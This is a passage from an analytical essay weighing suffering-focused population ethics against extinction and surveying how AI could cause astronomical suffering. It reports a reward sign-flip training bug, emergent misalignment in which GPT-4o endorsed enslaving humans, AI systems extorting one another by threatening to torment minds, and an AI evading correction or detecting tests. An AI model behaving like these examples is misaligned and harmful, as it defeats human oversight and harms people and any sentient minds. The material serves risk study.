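Against the strict view, Ord imagines a joyful utopia without any suffering that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people only the pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Someone who counts only suffering has no reason to prevent this. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that the example is persuasive because it describes the change as a threat to people who are already happy. By stipulation, nobody in the duller world is bothered by anything, and if we were deciding which of the two worlds to create from nothing,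 choosing the duller one would be less clearly a mistake. This answer has some merit when comparing E with distant futures, since nearly everyone concerned has yet to be born, but it is weak for D, which takes something away from people who are alive.

Ord argues against thresholds by describing a series of levels of suffering, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is only finitely worse than the one below it, a million people in agony are only finitely worse than a single pinprick. Some amount of happiness can make up for a pinprick, so a larger amount can make up for the agony. Anyone who denies this must say that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable step makes an infinite difference.

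Knutsson (2016) answers that the boundary need not be sharp. Adding one hair does not turn a bald man into a man with hair, yet some men are bald and others aren't. A threshold theorist need only claim that some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains, not that it is "infinitely worse". The center adds that Ord assumes we can represent the badness of suffering with ordinary numbers that add up, which threshold theorists deny. Vagueness makes it unclear where larger numbers stop making up for milder pain, but it doesn't explain why they stop, and I doubt many opponents will find that satisfying. But Ord's chain also has an awkward implication. If enough small pains can always outweigh agony, then a vast number of lives with welfare just below zero would be worse than ten billion people in agony. Many people find that conclusion unacceptable, and it led Mogensen to a threshold.

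Knutsson also mentions a view that avoids the chain, on which the value of happiness is capped but the badness of suffering is not. If the cap is 110 and the two count equally below it, the good future is worth 100, as before. A future a hundred times larger with the same mix has 11,000 units of happiness, which count as 110, and 1,000 of suffering, so its value is −890. On this view, a good future can become worse than extinction by growing, even if nobody's life gets worse.

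Ord objects that weak views make no sense because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so it is unclear what it means to give a unit of one more weight than a unit of the other. The center proposes felt intensity as the unit, and both it and Knutsson reply that equal weighting needs a common unit just as much. The dispute matters less for a severity scale than it seems. One person may think that torture is ten times as intense as the best joy and weigh the two equally, while another thinks that they are equally intense and gives torture ten times the weight. Both need ten hours of the best joy to make up for one hour of torture, so their scales will be identical.

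Ord thinks the most important objection is that these views can imply that a bargain everybody wants makes things worse. Suppose each person would accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. If suffering has a weight of 3, the bargain is worth 10 − 15 = −5 for each of them, so it counts as a change for the worse. The center and Knutsson reply that everyday examples, such as exercise or hard work, mostly trade one discomfort for another, since an unfit and unemployed person also suffers. They also say that the extra weight can apply earlier, in judging how much each experience contributes to a person's well-being. The 5 units of suffering would then outweigh the 10 of happiness for each person, and accepting the bargain would be a mistake.

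Ord's point seems to me a serious objection to high weights when the same people have both the happiness and the suffering. At a weight of 20, the good future is worse than nothing even if everyone in it is glad to be alive. Ord's point doesn't count against ranking S below E, because the minds in S get nothing in return for their suffering. It also counts for little when one life in twelve is pure misery, since the person living that life never agreed to the trade. Popper objected to this kind of trade, where one person suffers and others are happy.

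### Why suffering-focused writers oppose causing extinction

The writers discussed here generally argue against trying to cause extinction, even if their views imply that it can be an improvement, and some of their reasons are practical. E is a thought experiment, and no one can bring it about. Knutsson lists ways in which the death of all humans might increase suffering. Wild animals would have more room, and nobody would be left to help them. The species or aliens that might eventually replace humanity could be less compassionate. If AI caused the extinction, it might create vastly more sentient beings. He also lists considerations on the other side, such as the suffering that humans might spread through space, and doesn't claim that the net effect is clear.

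Cooperation is another reason. Few people share these values, and Knutsson says that negative utilitarians, like everyone else, have strong tactical reasons to compromise if they want to achieve their most important goals. He adds a stranger argument from decision theory. In a very large universe, there are probably many agents who reason much as we do. If someone decides to override everyone else's values, that is some evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same, at the expense of that person's own values. Each decision is only one piece of evidence, but with enough such agents it could greatly affect the calculation.

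Moral uncertainty is another reason to give suffering more weight. DiGiovanni argues that someone unsure which moral view is right may do best to choose actions that look good on many views. Severe suffering is bad on almost every view, which favours improving the future's experiences over changing how many there are. Causing extinction would be a catastrophe on most views, and it would end any chance of discovering a mistake. DiGiovanni doubts the further conclusion, drawn by some longtermists, that preventing extinction should come first, because in a future with an s-risk people would probably also have lost the power to act on better values.

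Finally, people who think suffering matters most can also value other things. The center says that writers such as Mayerfeld and Clark Wolf combine the asymmetry with values that forbid attempts to destroy the world. A version of negative utilitarianism that counts frustrated preferences treats a painless death as bad for anyone who wanted to live. Mogensen also points to arguments by Samuel Scheffler and Frick that some reasons to conserve humanity do not depend on how good populations are.

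The arguments from cooperation, backfire and uncertainty would not persuade someone who was certain of both the strict view and success. They concern how people should act, and they don't change the strict view's ranking of E as better than almost every inhabited future. Rights and preferences against dying can change that ranking, because they make the deaths of eight billion people bad in a way that a tally of suffering leaves out.

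### What people say in surveys

Caviola and colleagues put some of these questions to the public in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one experiment, with 474 American participants, some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either as happy as someone falling in love or as unhappy as someone under torture. The researchers asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The average answer was about 76 per cent. The other participants judged a single life that mixed the two feelings, and on average wanted 75 per cent of its time to be happy. If the two feelings are equally intense, both figures correspond to giving about three times as much weight to suffering as to happiness.

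Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. To test this, the researchers told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that people experiencing an hour of each would regard it as neutral overall. The average fell to about 62 per cent for populations and 60 per cent for single lives, which gives suffering roughly 1.5 times the weight of happiness. Much of the apparent weight in the torture question therefore probably came from intensity. The most common answer was 51, and 37 per cent of participants said 50 or 51, which gives equal feelings equal or almost equal weight.

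I would not read the percentages as precise weights. In a third experiment, with 356 people, the researchers used a scale from −100 to 100 on which very mild feelings were at −1 and 1. Participants wanted 62 per cent of people to be extremely happy to make up for mild suffering in the rest, and 82 per cent to be mildly happy to make up for extreme suffering in the rest. Taken literally, the first answer implies that suffering counts about 160 times as much as equally intense happiness, and the second that it counts less than 0.05 times as much. Participants seem to have considered partly whether the happy were a clear majority, rather than multiplying the number of people by the intensity of their feelings.

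Still, the answers are direct evidence about S. On average, participants thought a world needed a majority of happy people to be better than no world, and S has no comparable happiness. The answers also leave the ordinary good future well above zero. The good future in the table would be worth 95 at a weight of 1.5 and 80 at a weight of 3.

The results give less support to the procreation asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives, and to rate the result from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person averaged 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person averaged 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, participants considered a couple deciding whether to have a child. Nearly 75 per cent thought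 that both a happy life and a miserable one would be morally relevant to the decision, and 15 per cent thought that only a miserable one would be.

People's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, however. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey that asked people how many happy lives per unhappy life they would need before pushing a button to create a new world. The average was roughly 100 to 1, far higher than in the good future above. A few enormous answers can pull up such an average, and the center has an interest in the outcome, but the result fits a small, older pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman. They asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and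 all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. Both studies asked about pressing a button, though, and people may judge a mixed world acceptable but still refuse to inflict its suffering themselves.

Large numbers also seem to confuse people. Participants in experiments by Caviola and colleagues thought that adding suffering people to a miserable world made it better if the newcomers suffered slightly less than everyone else, which raised the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they more strongly preferred the world with less total suffering. Unreflective answers like these are a poor guide to how much worse a large amount of suffering is than a small one.

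The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. One, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the finding that people do not hold the procreation asymmetry, because he expected people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. Reinstein, who summarized the evaluations, called the paper a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what the public thinks.

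Surveys about extinction measure a different judgment. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about how people compare the destruction of nearly everyone with the destruction of everyone. They surveyed 2,507 people from the British and American public and from British universities. Participants thought that human extinction needs to be prevented, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. According to Schubert (2018), Parfit's explanation was that people focus on the individuals who suffer and die. The animal result fits this explanation, since people usually think of animals as a species rather than as individuals.

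This finding suggests that most people would not put a large gap on a severity scale between 99 per cent of humanity dying and all of it. It is not evidence that the public thinks the loss of future happy lives does not matter. The people who rated a world with one more happy person as better were judging the new life itself, whereas someone picturing a catastrophe may not think about the lives that would have come later. The evidence for how people judge S comes from the other experiments, in which participants rated a world without enough happiness as worse than no world.

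## How AI could cause suffering on a vast scale

Every moral view compared so far ranks S below E, but that ranking matters in practice only if something could bring S about. The physical capacity for this may exist. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A trillionth of that is 10¹³, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. A civilisation with many stars could therefore cause more suffering than has occurred in all of history while using a tiny share of its resources.

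The proposed causes differ mainly in what the AI, or the person who controls it, is trying to do. The suffering may be a side effect of some other goal, or somebody may intend it. It could also come from an AI whose makers meant it to care about minds but got its goal wrong.

### Suffering as a by-product

An AI that runs a large economy may give much of the work to subordinate agents, some in robots and others existing only as programs. Sotala and Gloor argue that these workers might suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour, for example by making an animal protect an injured leg, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might therefore give its workers something like pain to make them effective. Humans evolved empathy in groups whose members depended on one another, and an AI with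 no rivals or partners would lack that reason to care how its workers felt.

There might be too little happiness to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions like fear and disgust prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive emotions like joy lead people to play and explore, which builds their skills and friendships over time. A ruler that wanted to stay in control would have a use for fixed responses but little use for workers who built up resources of their own, so it might create minds that often feel bad and rarely feel good.

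An AI could also care about this suffering and still accept it. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A utilitarian AI that took this figure literally would regard a year spent designing painless workers as a loss of about 3 × 10²¹ lives, so it might send out workers that suffer instead. The outcome would be an s-risk but probably not S, since the AI would go on to create far more happiness than suffering.

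Competition could have a similar effect in a world with many powers. Bostrom imagines an economy of human minds copied onto computers, and notes that anxious or unhappy copies might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that his argument depends on economic pressure happening to favor wellbeing.

The best evidence that people will tolerate vast suffering for convenience is historical. Slave ships took close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, mainly because their labour was profitable. DiGiovanni estimates that meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. In both cases, technology that made people richer also made it easier to exploit victims whose interests counted for little.

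The history of factory farming also supports the main doubt about this mechanism. Sotala and Gloor cite an essay by Ben West, who argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farming exists because it is a cheap way to make meat, so a cheaper method without animals could end it. By the same reasoning, digital workers will suffer in large numbers only if minds that suffer are cheaper than minds that don't, or if nobody bothers to check whether they suffer.

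Engineers may have more freedom than evolution had in choosing how to motivate a mind. In a learning task of fixed length, adding the same number to every reward does not change which behaviour earns the most. A designer could therefore replace a scale from −10 to 0 with one from 0 to 10 without changing how the worker behaves. Nobody knows whether the second worker would feel any better. The philosopher David Pearce has long argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", in which a setback only makes them less happy. DiGiovanni concludes that an s-risk from digital labour is unlikely by default if such minds are very easy to build, but that otherwise some rulers will have too little incentive to build them.

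Detailed simulations are another possible source of suffering. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for cases in which an AI mistreats conscious minds inside its own computations. An AI might simulate people to study psychology, put them through various situations, and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligent civilisations arise and whether it is likely to meet one. If the simulated animals can feel, each full run would repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation. DiGiovanni thinks many kinds of civilisation would want such forecasts, and that those running the simulations might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate or to save effort.

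Useful forecasts probably don't require that much detail. Weather forecasters do not track every molecule, and a superintelligence could presumably predict a great deal about people without creating any. The same concern for efficiency that might lead an AI to use pain in its workers would discourage it from simulating a nervous system where a formula would do. The danger from simulations is therefore greatest where no simpler method would work.

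Animals could also suffer on other planets. People who value untouched nature might spread life through space by making planets habitable or sending microbes to them, a practice called directed panspermia. If nobody looked after the animals that evolved, the suffering of Earth's wildlife would recur on each planet. AI contributes by making space travel practical. DiGiovanni concedes that the incentive to create biological life may be weak. Animals also appeared on Earth only about three billion years after microbes, and a similar delay elsewhere would leave plenty of time for somebody to intervene. Some of these animals may have lives worth living, so this mechanism is more likely to produce an s-risk than S.

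### Cruel rulers

Other scenarios involve someone who wants the suffering. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people who score very highly on at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits tend to occur together, so someone who enjoys causing pain is also more likely than average to seek power and be good at manipulation.

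Althaus and Baumann point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler ordered the filming of the executions of men who had plotted against him in 1944 and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. But all three died, and other people eventually changed or ended their regimes. An AI that reliably obeyed its owner could remove both limits, as in MacAskill's scenario of machine-enforced rule. The ruler could then have any number of digital minds as victims, and heal or restart them at will.

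This mechanism requires the wrong person to succeed in controlling AI, so technical progress toward more obedient AI systems could make it more likely.

Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may be quicker to notice cruelty in leaders who caused great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as war and corruption, fairly weak. They still think character matters under autocracy, and cite Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew as rulers who held great power and used it comparatively well.

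The main reason to doubt that such a regime would arise is that totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism seems more likely. Martin gives this reason in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, where he rates the plausibility of an expansionist and permanent totalitarian state as low, though he describes his scores as rough intuitions. His severity score measures how likely a scenario is to destroy humanity's long-term potential, so it cannot distinguish a comfortable lock-in from a cruel one. He enters question marks for a category that includes "suffering conscious AI", because its severity depends on philosophical assumptions.

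A regime can also cause misery without a sadist in charge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) describes North Korea as a country where most of the 26 million people live in misery, nearly half of them malnourished, under a government that has lasted since 1948. That government has killed far fewer people in recent decades than the worst regimes of the past, so a scale based on deaths would rank it low. North Korea resembles T on a small scale, but unlike T, it has neighbours and rulers who age.

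The essay's main concern is people who combine absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. By its count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. Its survey of 3,082 adults in six countries was about punishment, and the analysis covers the 1,084 who met the inclusion criteria. The researchers counted those who gave three consistent answers: that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever, that the worst people should feel unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

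The figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence of what anybody would do. Online respondents often click through abstract questions without much thought, the samples were not representative, and translation may have changed the meaning. The essay also notes that mainstream Christian and Muslim teaching leaves such judgement to God, so most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemous. But its argument requires only a few people with both the wish and the means to create one. A fanatical state that permanently controlled 1 per cent of the reachable universe could produce astronomical suffering while everyone else lived well.

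Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and lets them do as they like there. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, there would be torture in about 8,000 planets or galaxies. This would also be an s-risk, but it would not be S if the other owners' worlds were happy.

### Threats between AI systems

A permanent tyranny requires one power to win. If several powerful AI systems share the world instead, conflict between them could cause suffering that none of them seeks for its own sake.

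Suppose one AI, A, threatens to create vast numbers of tormented minds unless another AI, B, which cares about suffering, hands over ten units of resources. Carrying out the threat would use up two of A's own units. If B gives in with probability *p*, and A carries out the threat whenever B refuses, A gains an average of 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) units, which is positive when *p* is above one sixth. A could therefore gain on average even if B refused four times out of five, and the minds would suffer each time B refused.

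The calculation assumes that A will carry out its threat if B refuses. But once B has refused, A gains nothing by using two units on cruelty, so B has reason to expect a bluff. A therefore needs a way to bind itself in advance, and AI systems might be better at this than people, for example because others could inspect their code. But B could use the same method to bind itself never to give in, and if A knew this beforehand, it would have no reason to make the threat. The danger is greatest when A can't tell whether B would give in, or when each side commits itself before learning what the other has done.

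Political scientists use similar ideas to explain wars that leave both sides worse off. States misjudge one another's strength or resolve, cannot trust one another's promises, or fight over something they regard as indivisible. DiGiovanni expects these causes to apply to AI systems insofar as they behave like rational players in a game. He adds that systems trained separately may have different ideas of a fair bargain. If one demands equal shares and the other demands shares in proportion to military strength, both may hold out for what they consider reasonable. The essay on fanaticism argues that a fanatic's threats are easier to believe than his promises, which makes war more likely than compromise.

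There is no direct evidence that powerful AI systems would behave this way, because no such systems have faced one another over such stakes. The parallel with human war may also exaggerate the danger. Any outcome in which A carries out its threat is worse for both sides than a settlement they could have reached, so capable systems would have a strong incentive to find one. One of the methods researchers have proposed to help is a surrogate goal, which makes B care as much about some harmless event as about the harm A would otherwise threaten. A would then threaten the harmless event, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. It remains uncertain whether competing developers would build this in, and whether other AI systems would accept it.

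A threat to cause suffering has no force unless at least one party cares about the victims. Two AI systems indifferent to suffering might destroy each other's factories, but neither would have reason to torture minds to pressure the other. For this reason, Sotala and Gloor warn against giving an AI a simple backup goal of reducing suffering. In a world with several superintelligences, the others would then have a reason to create suffering as leverage.

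### When an AI's goal is almost right

An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to keep people in pain. DiGiovanni argues that an AI whose developers nearly succeed in teaching it human values poses a greater risk of suffering, because its decisions would take suffering into account, and a small error could give it the wrong goal. An AI trying to fill the universe with happy minds might fill it with miserable ones if it misunderstood what happiness is.

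The AI could also learn the wrong values, or learn them from the wrong people. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the improper dreams it might cause were worse than the pain. An AI that learned from historical records, or extrapolated from them badly, could give similar ideas more weight than avoiding suffering. It might even learn to admire cruelty, since people have sometimes celebrated it.

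A real training run once went wrong in the most direct way, by reversing the goal. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model at OpenAI to write text that people rated highly. Their method had two parts. A reward model, trained on human judgements, gave each piece of text a score *r*. A penalty, KL, grew as the model's writing moved away from ordinary language. With β as the weight of the penalty, the model was meant to maximise

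*r* − β × KL

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also changed the sign of the penalty. The result was a model that in effect maximised

−*r* − β × KL

The model therefore learned to write the lowest-rated text it could in natural language. Raters had been told to give very low scores to anything sexually explicit, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like the cord any Toyota worker can pull to halt the production line could have stopped it.

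The case shows that a sign error can make an AI pursue the wrong goal skilfully instead of making it useless. This happened because the reward model had already learned what people disliked most and the rest of the system still worked. But the harm was a batch of obscene text, which anyone could recognise at a glance. For a similar error to cause S, the AI would have to value minds, have great power to act in the world, and avoid correction until it became unstoppable. Developers also test their models far more than they did in 2019, although testing is less reassuring if the AI can detect that it is being tested.

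Smaller reversals are common. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls flipped labels "ubiquitous" in the data that developers collect from human raters, and proposes a training method that allows for them. These errors are much less dangerous than the 2019 bug. If a rater prefers answer X to answer Y with probability *P*, and each label flips at random with probability *q*, the training data will show X as preferred with probability *P*(1 − 2*q*) + *q*. When *P* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, this is 0.68, so X still wins, but by a smaller margin. Random flips reverse the preference the model learns only if more than half the labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues assume, more realistically, that the chance of a flip depends on the example. In that case, most labels could be wrong for one kind of question even if errors are rare elsewhere.

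Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice, and it did something of this kind in about a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for similar code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The apparent malice of the examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

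Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers traced the effect partly to patterns inside the model that resemble a villainous character in its training texts. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Language models appear to learn what bad behaviour looks like from human writing, and narrow training can make them behave that way across many subjects.

This is evidence against the assumption that an AI will be malicious only if somebody makes it so. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would pursue suffering consistently, because the altered models gave harmless answers most of the time, and cruel remarks in a chat do not show that a model has a lasting goal. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that training might select for spite or revenge if these helped AI systems win against one another. An AI with such a motive would be more dangerous than one that imitates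 a villain, because competition would reward it for acting on the motive.

### Keeping designs far from such outcomes

To guard against a reversed goal, Yudkowsky proposes never giving an AI a complete description of what humans value, so that no reversal could direct it towards the states that people consider worse than death. For example, if an AI's only goal were to make as much of a certain medicine as possible, reversing that goal would lead it to prevent the medicine from existing. This might be disastrous, but the AI would have no reason to cause torment. Sotala and Gloor add that the approach would also protect against extortion, because nobody can threaten an AI with harm to something it does not value.

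However, an AI with no concern for suffering will not avoid causing it as a by-product. The safeguard against a reversed goal therefore increases the risk of suffering in worker minds and simulations, unless the AI's tasks are so limited that it never builds any. The proposal suits an AI that does one job under supervision much better than one that runs a civilisation.

Yudkowsky described the idea in 2017, and it is harder to apply to language models because their training text includes many accounts of what people dread, and developers cannot easily keep that knowledge out. They can try to keep it out of the model's goals, but the emergent misalignment results suggest that further training may change how a model uses its knowledge.

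Partial progress on alignment could also increase the danger before reducing it. A completely indifferent AI has no reason to aim at suffering, and a perfectly aligned one would prevent it, but DiGiovanni notes that the risk of a near miss may rise as designs move from indifference toward alignment. He therefore doubts that general alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, although such work would make an indifferent AI less likely.

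### Whether digital minds can suffer

Most of these scenarios reach the scale of S only if computers can have experiences. The table shows how much each depends on this.

| Cause | What the AI or its owner wants | If computers cannot suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Worker minds and simulations | Something else, with no care taken over suffering | No suffering, unless the workers are biological |
| Spread of wildlife | Untouched nature | Unchanged |
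| Cruel rulers | Power or punishment | People still suffer, as in T |
| Threats | Concessions from an opponent that cares | Threats against people and animals remain |
| Near misses | A flawed or reversed version of what people value | An AI that creates living minds could still cause suffering |

There is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences. Many philosophers hold that experience depends on how a system processes information, in which case a computer could feel if it processed information in the right way. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, assumed this and drew up fourteen indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*,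 argued that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future and that companies should start preparing for it.

Other researchers think a system's physical makeup matters. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. If so, a simulated brain would not feel anything, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. They conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience even while running a perfect copy of a human brain, but that a machine with different hardware might be conscious. A chatbot's statements about its feelings do little to settle the question, because it learned to talk from people who describe their own.

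A system could have experiences without being able to suffer. It might see colours, for example, but feel neither pleasure nor pain. Sotala and Gloor observe that the simpler the requirements for suffering, the more often an indifferent AI would create it by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, then suffering may be uncommon among worker minds. Such a narrow requirement would do much less to limit suffering inflicted by cruel rulers, because someone who wanted victims would look for a design that could feel pain. The requirements for suffering therefore matter most when suffering is a by-product, the one kind that can arise without anyone having suffering in mind.

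### Why S seems less likely than extinction

An AI can cause human extinction through indifference if it is powerful enough and has a use for the land, energy or materials that people need to live. S requires that vast numbers of minds exist and stay in existence, that something keeps causing them pain, and that no comparable happiness arises elsewhere. Unlike extinction, S also takes continuing resources, which an indifferent AI would rather use for something else. These extra conditions support DiGiovanni's judgement that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction.

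S requires that no comparable happiness arises. Sotala and Gloor report Carl Shulman's argument that civilisations might devote some resources to producing as much pleasure as possible and some to producing as much suffering as possible. If the two took about the same resources to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure would leave more happiness than suffering overall. S would then be unlikely unless a single power without compassion prevented anyone from creating that happiness.

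Sotala and Gloor nevertheless claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. They show that s-risks have several possible causes, but they do not estimate the probability of any of them, and all of them could be very unlikely. Their claim also covers futures that contain astronomical suffering but are still good overall, which are easier to bring about than S.

The argument from indifference is strong against threats, cruelty and near misses, which all require someone to care about suffering in some way. It is much weaker against suffering as a by-product, because an AI that wiped out humanity through indifference could be just as indifferent to the workers it built afterwards. If the most efficient workers feel nothing, the result is close to E, but if they feel pain and little else, the takeover leads to S, with human extinction as its first stage.

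## How the ranking changes risk estimates

An outcome that is much less likely than extinction can still have a larger expected loss if it is bad enough. Checking whether this is true of S requires a probability and a value for each outcome. Researchers and journalists quote many probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but these are estimates of different things, and few separate E from D, T and S.

### What the surveys ask

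Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest wave, which researchers answered in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

One of its questions is how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" will be for humans. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divide 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". E clearly belongs in the worst category, and most people would presumably put T there too. D is harder to place, because a respondent who cares mainly about comfort could call it neutral or even good on balance. S counts only for its effects on humans, because the question doesn't cover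 anyone else.

Another question is about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". E fits this wording, and D probably does, though some might doubt that a comfortable life without power is "similarly" severe. T fits if an AI rules. If a human dictator rules through AI, a respondent could reasonably answer that most humans have lost power but the species has not. S fits if the humans in it are dead or powerless, but not if human owners stay in control and torment digital minds.

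In 2023, the median answer to this second question was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. In the 2024 wave, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the invitees were drawn.

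The 2023 answers seem inconsistent. IFLScience reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10 per cent chance. Only 38 per cent gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. If extinction and everything similarly severe are extremely bad, the second share should be at least as large as the first, especially since the second question assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives. Some respondents may have been thinking of an outcome like D, which they consider disempowerment but not extremely bad. Having to divide 100 points among five outcomes may also have left fewer for the worst one.

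Estimates can change greatly with the wording of a question and with who answers it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median dates for high-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labour differed by more than 69 years, although the two sound similar. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly changed version of that question to the audience of an event at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" development, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion.

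Questions in forecasting tournaments are about deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. D and T are outside this definition because billions of people survive in both. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that specialists put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent. Practised forecasters gave roughly a tenth of that figure. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. This newer question covers more than extinction, but it still excludes any catastrophe that leaves people alive and miserable.

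| Wording | E | D | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" for humans | Yes | Depends on the respondent | Probably | Only through its effect on humans |
| AI Impacts: extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Yes | Probably | Yes if an AI rules, unclear if a person does | Only if humans die or lose power |
| Persuasion Tournament: fewer than 5,000 people left | Yes | No | No | Only if almost all humans die |
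| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: at least 10 per cent of people killed | Yes | No | Only if it kills that many | Only if it kills that many |

All four wordings are about people, so a respondent could answer any of them without deciding whether digital minds can suffer. An s-risk that occurs while humanity prospers would not raise any of these figures.

### What "P(doom)" means

AI researchers often call their estimate of catastrophe "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) defines it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and contrasts this with "survival stories", in which humanity survives into the far future. Taken literally, this definition excludes D and T, as well as any version of S in which humans survive. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" to cover several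 routes to catastrophe, from engineered pandemics to AI that escapes control.

Individual estimates differ in the outcome, the time horizon and the conditions, so comparing the percentages alone is misleading.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10 per cent | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10 to 20 per cent | Human extinction |
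| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50 per cent | Human extinction, with no stated time horizon |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70 per cent | Extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25 per cent | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20 per cent | AI turning out "catastrophic" |

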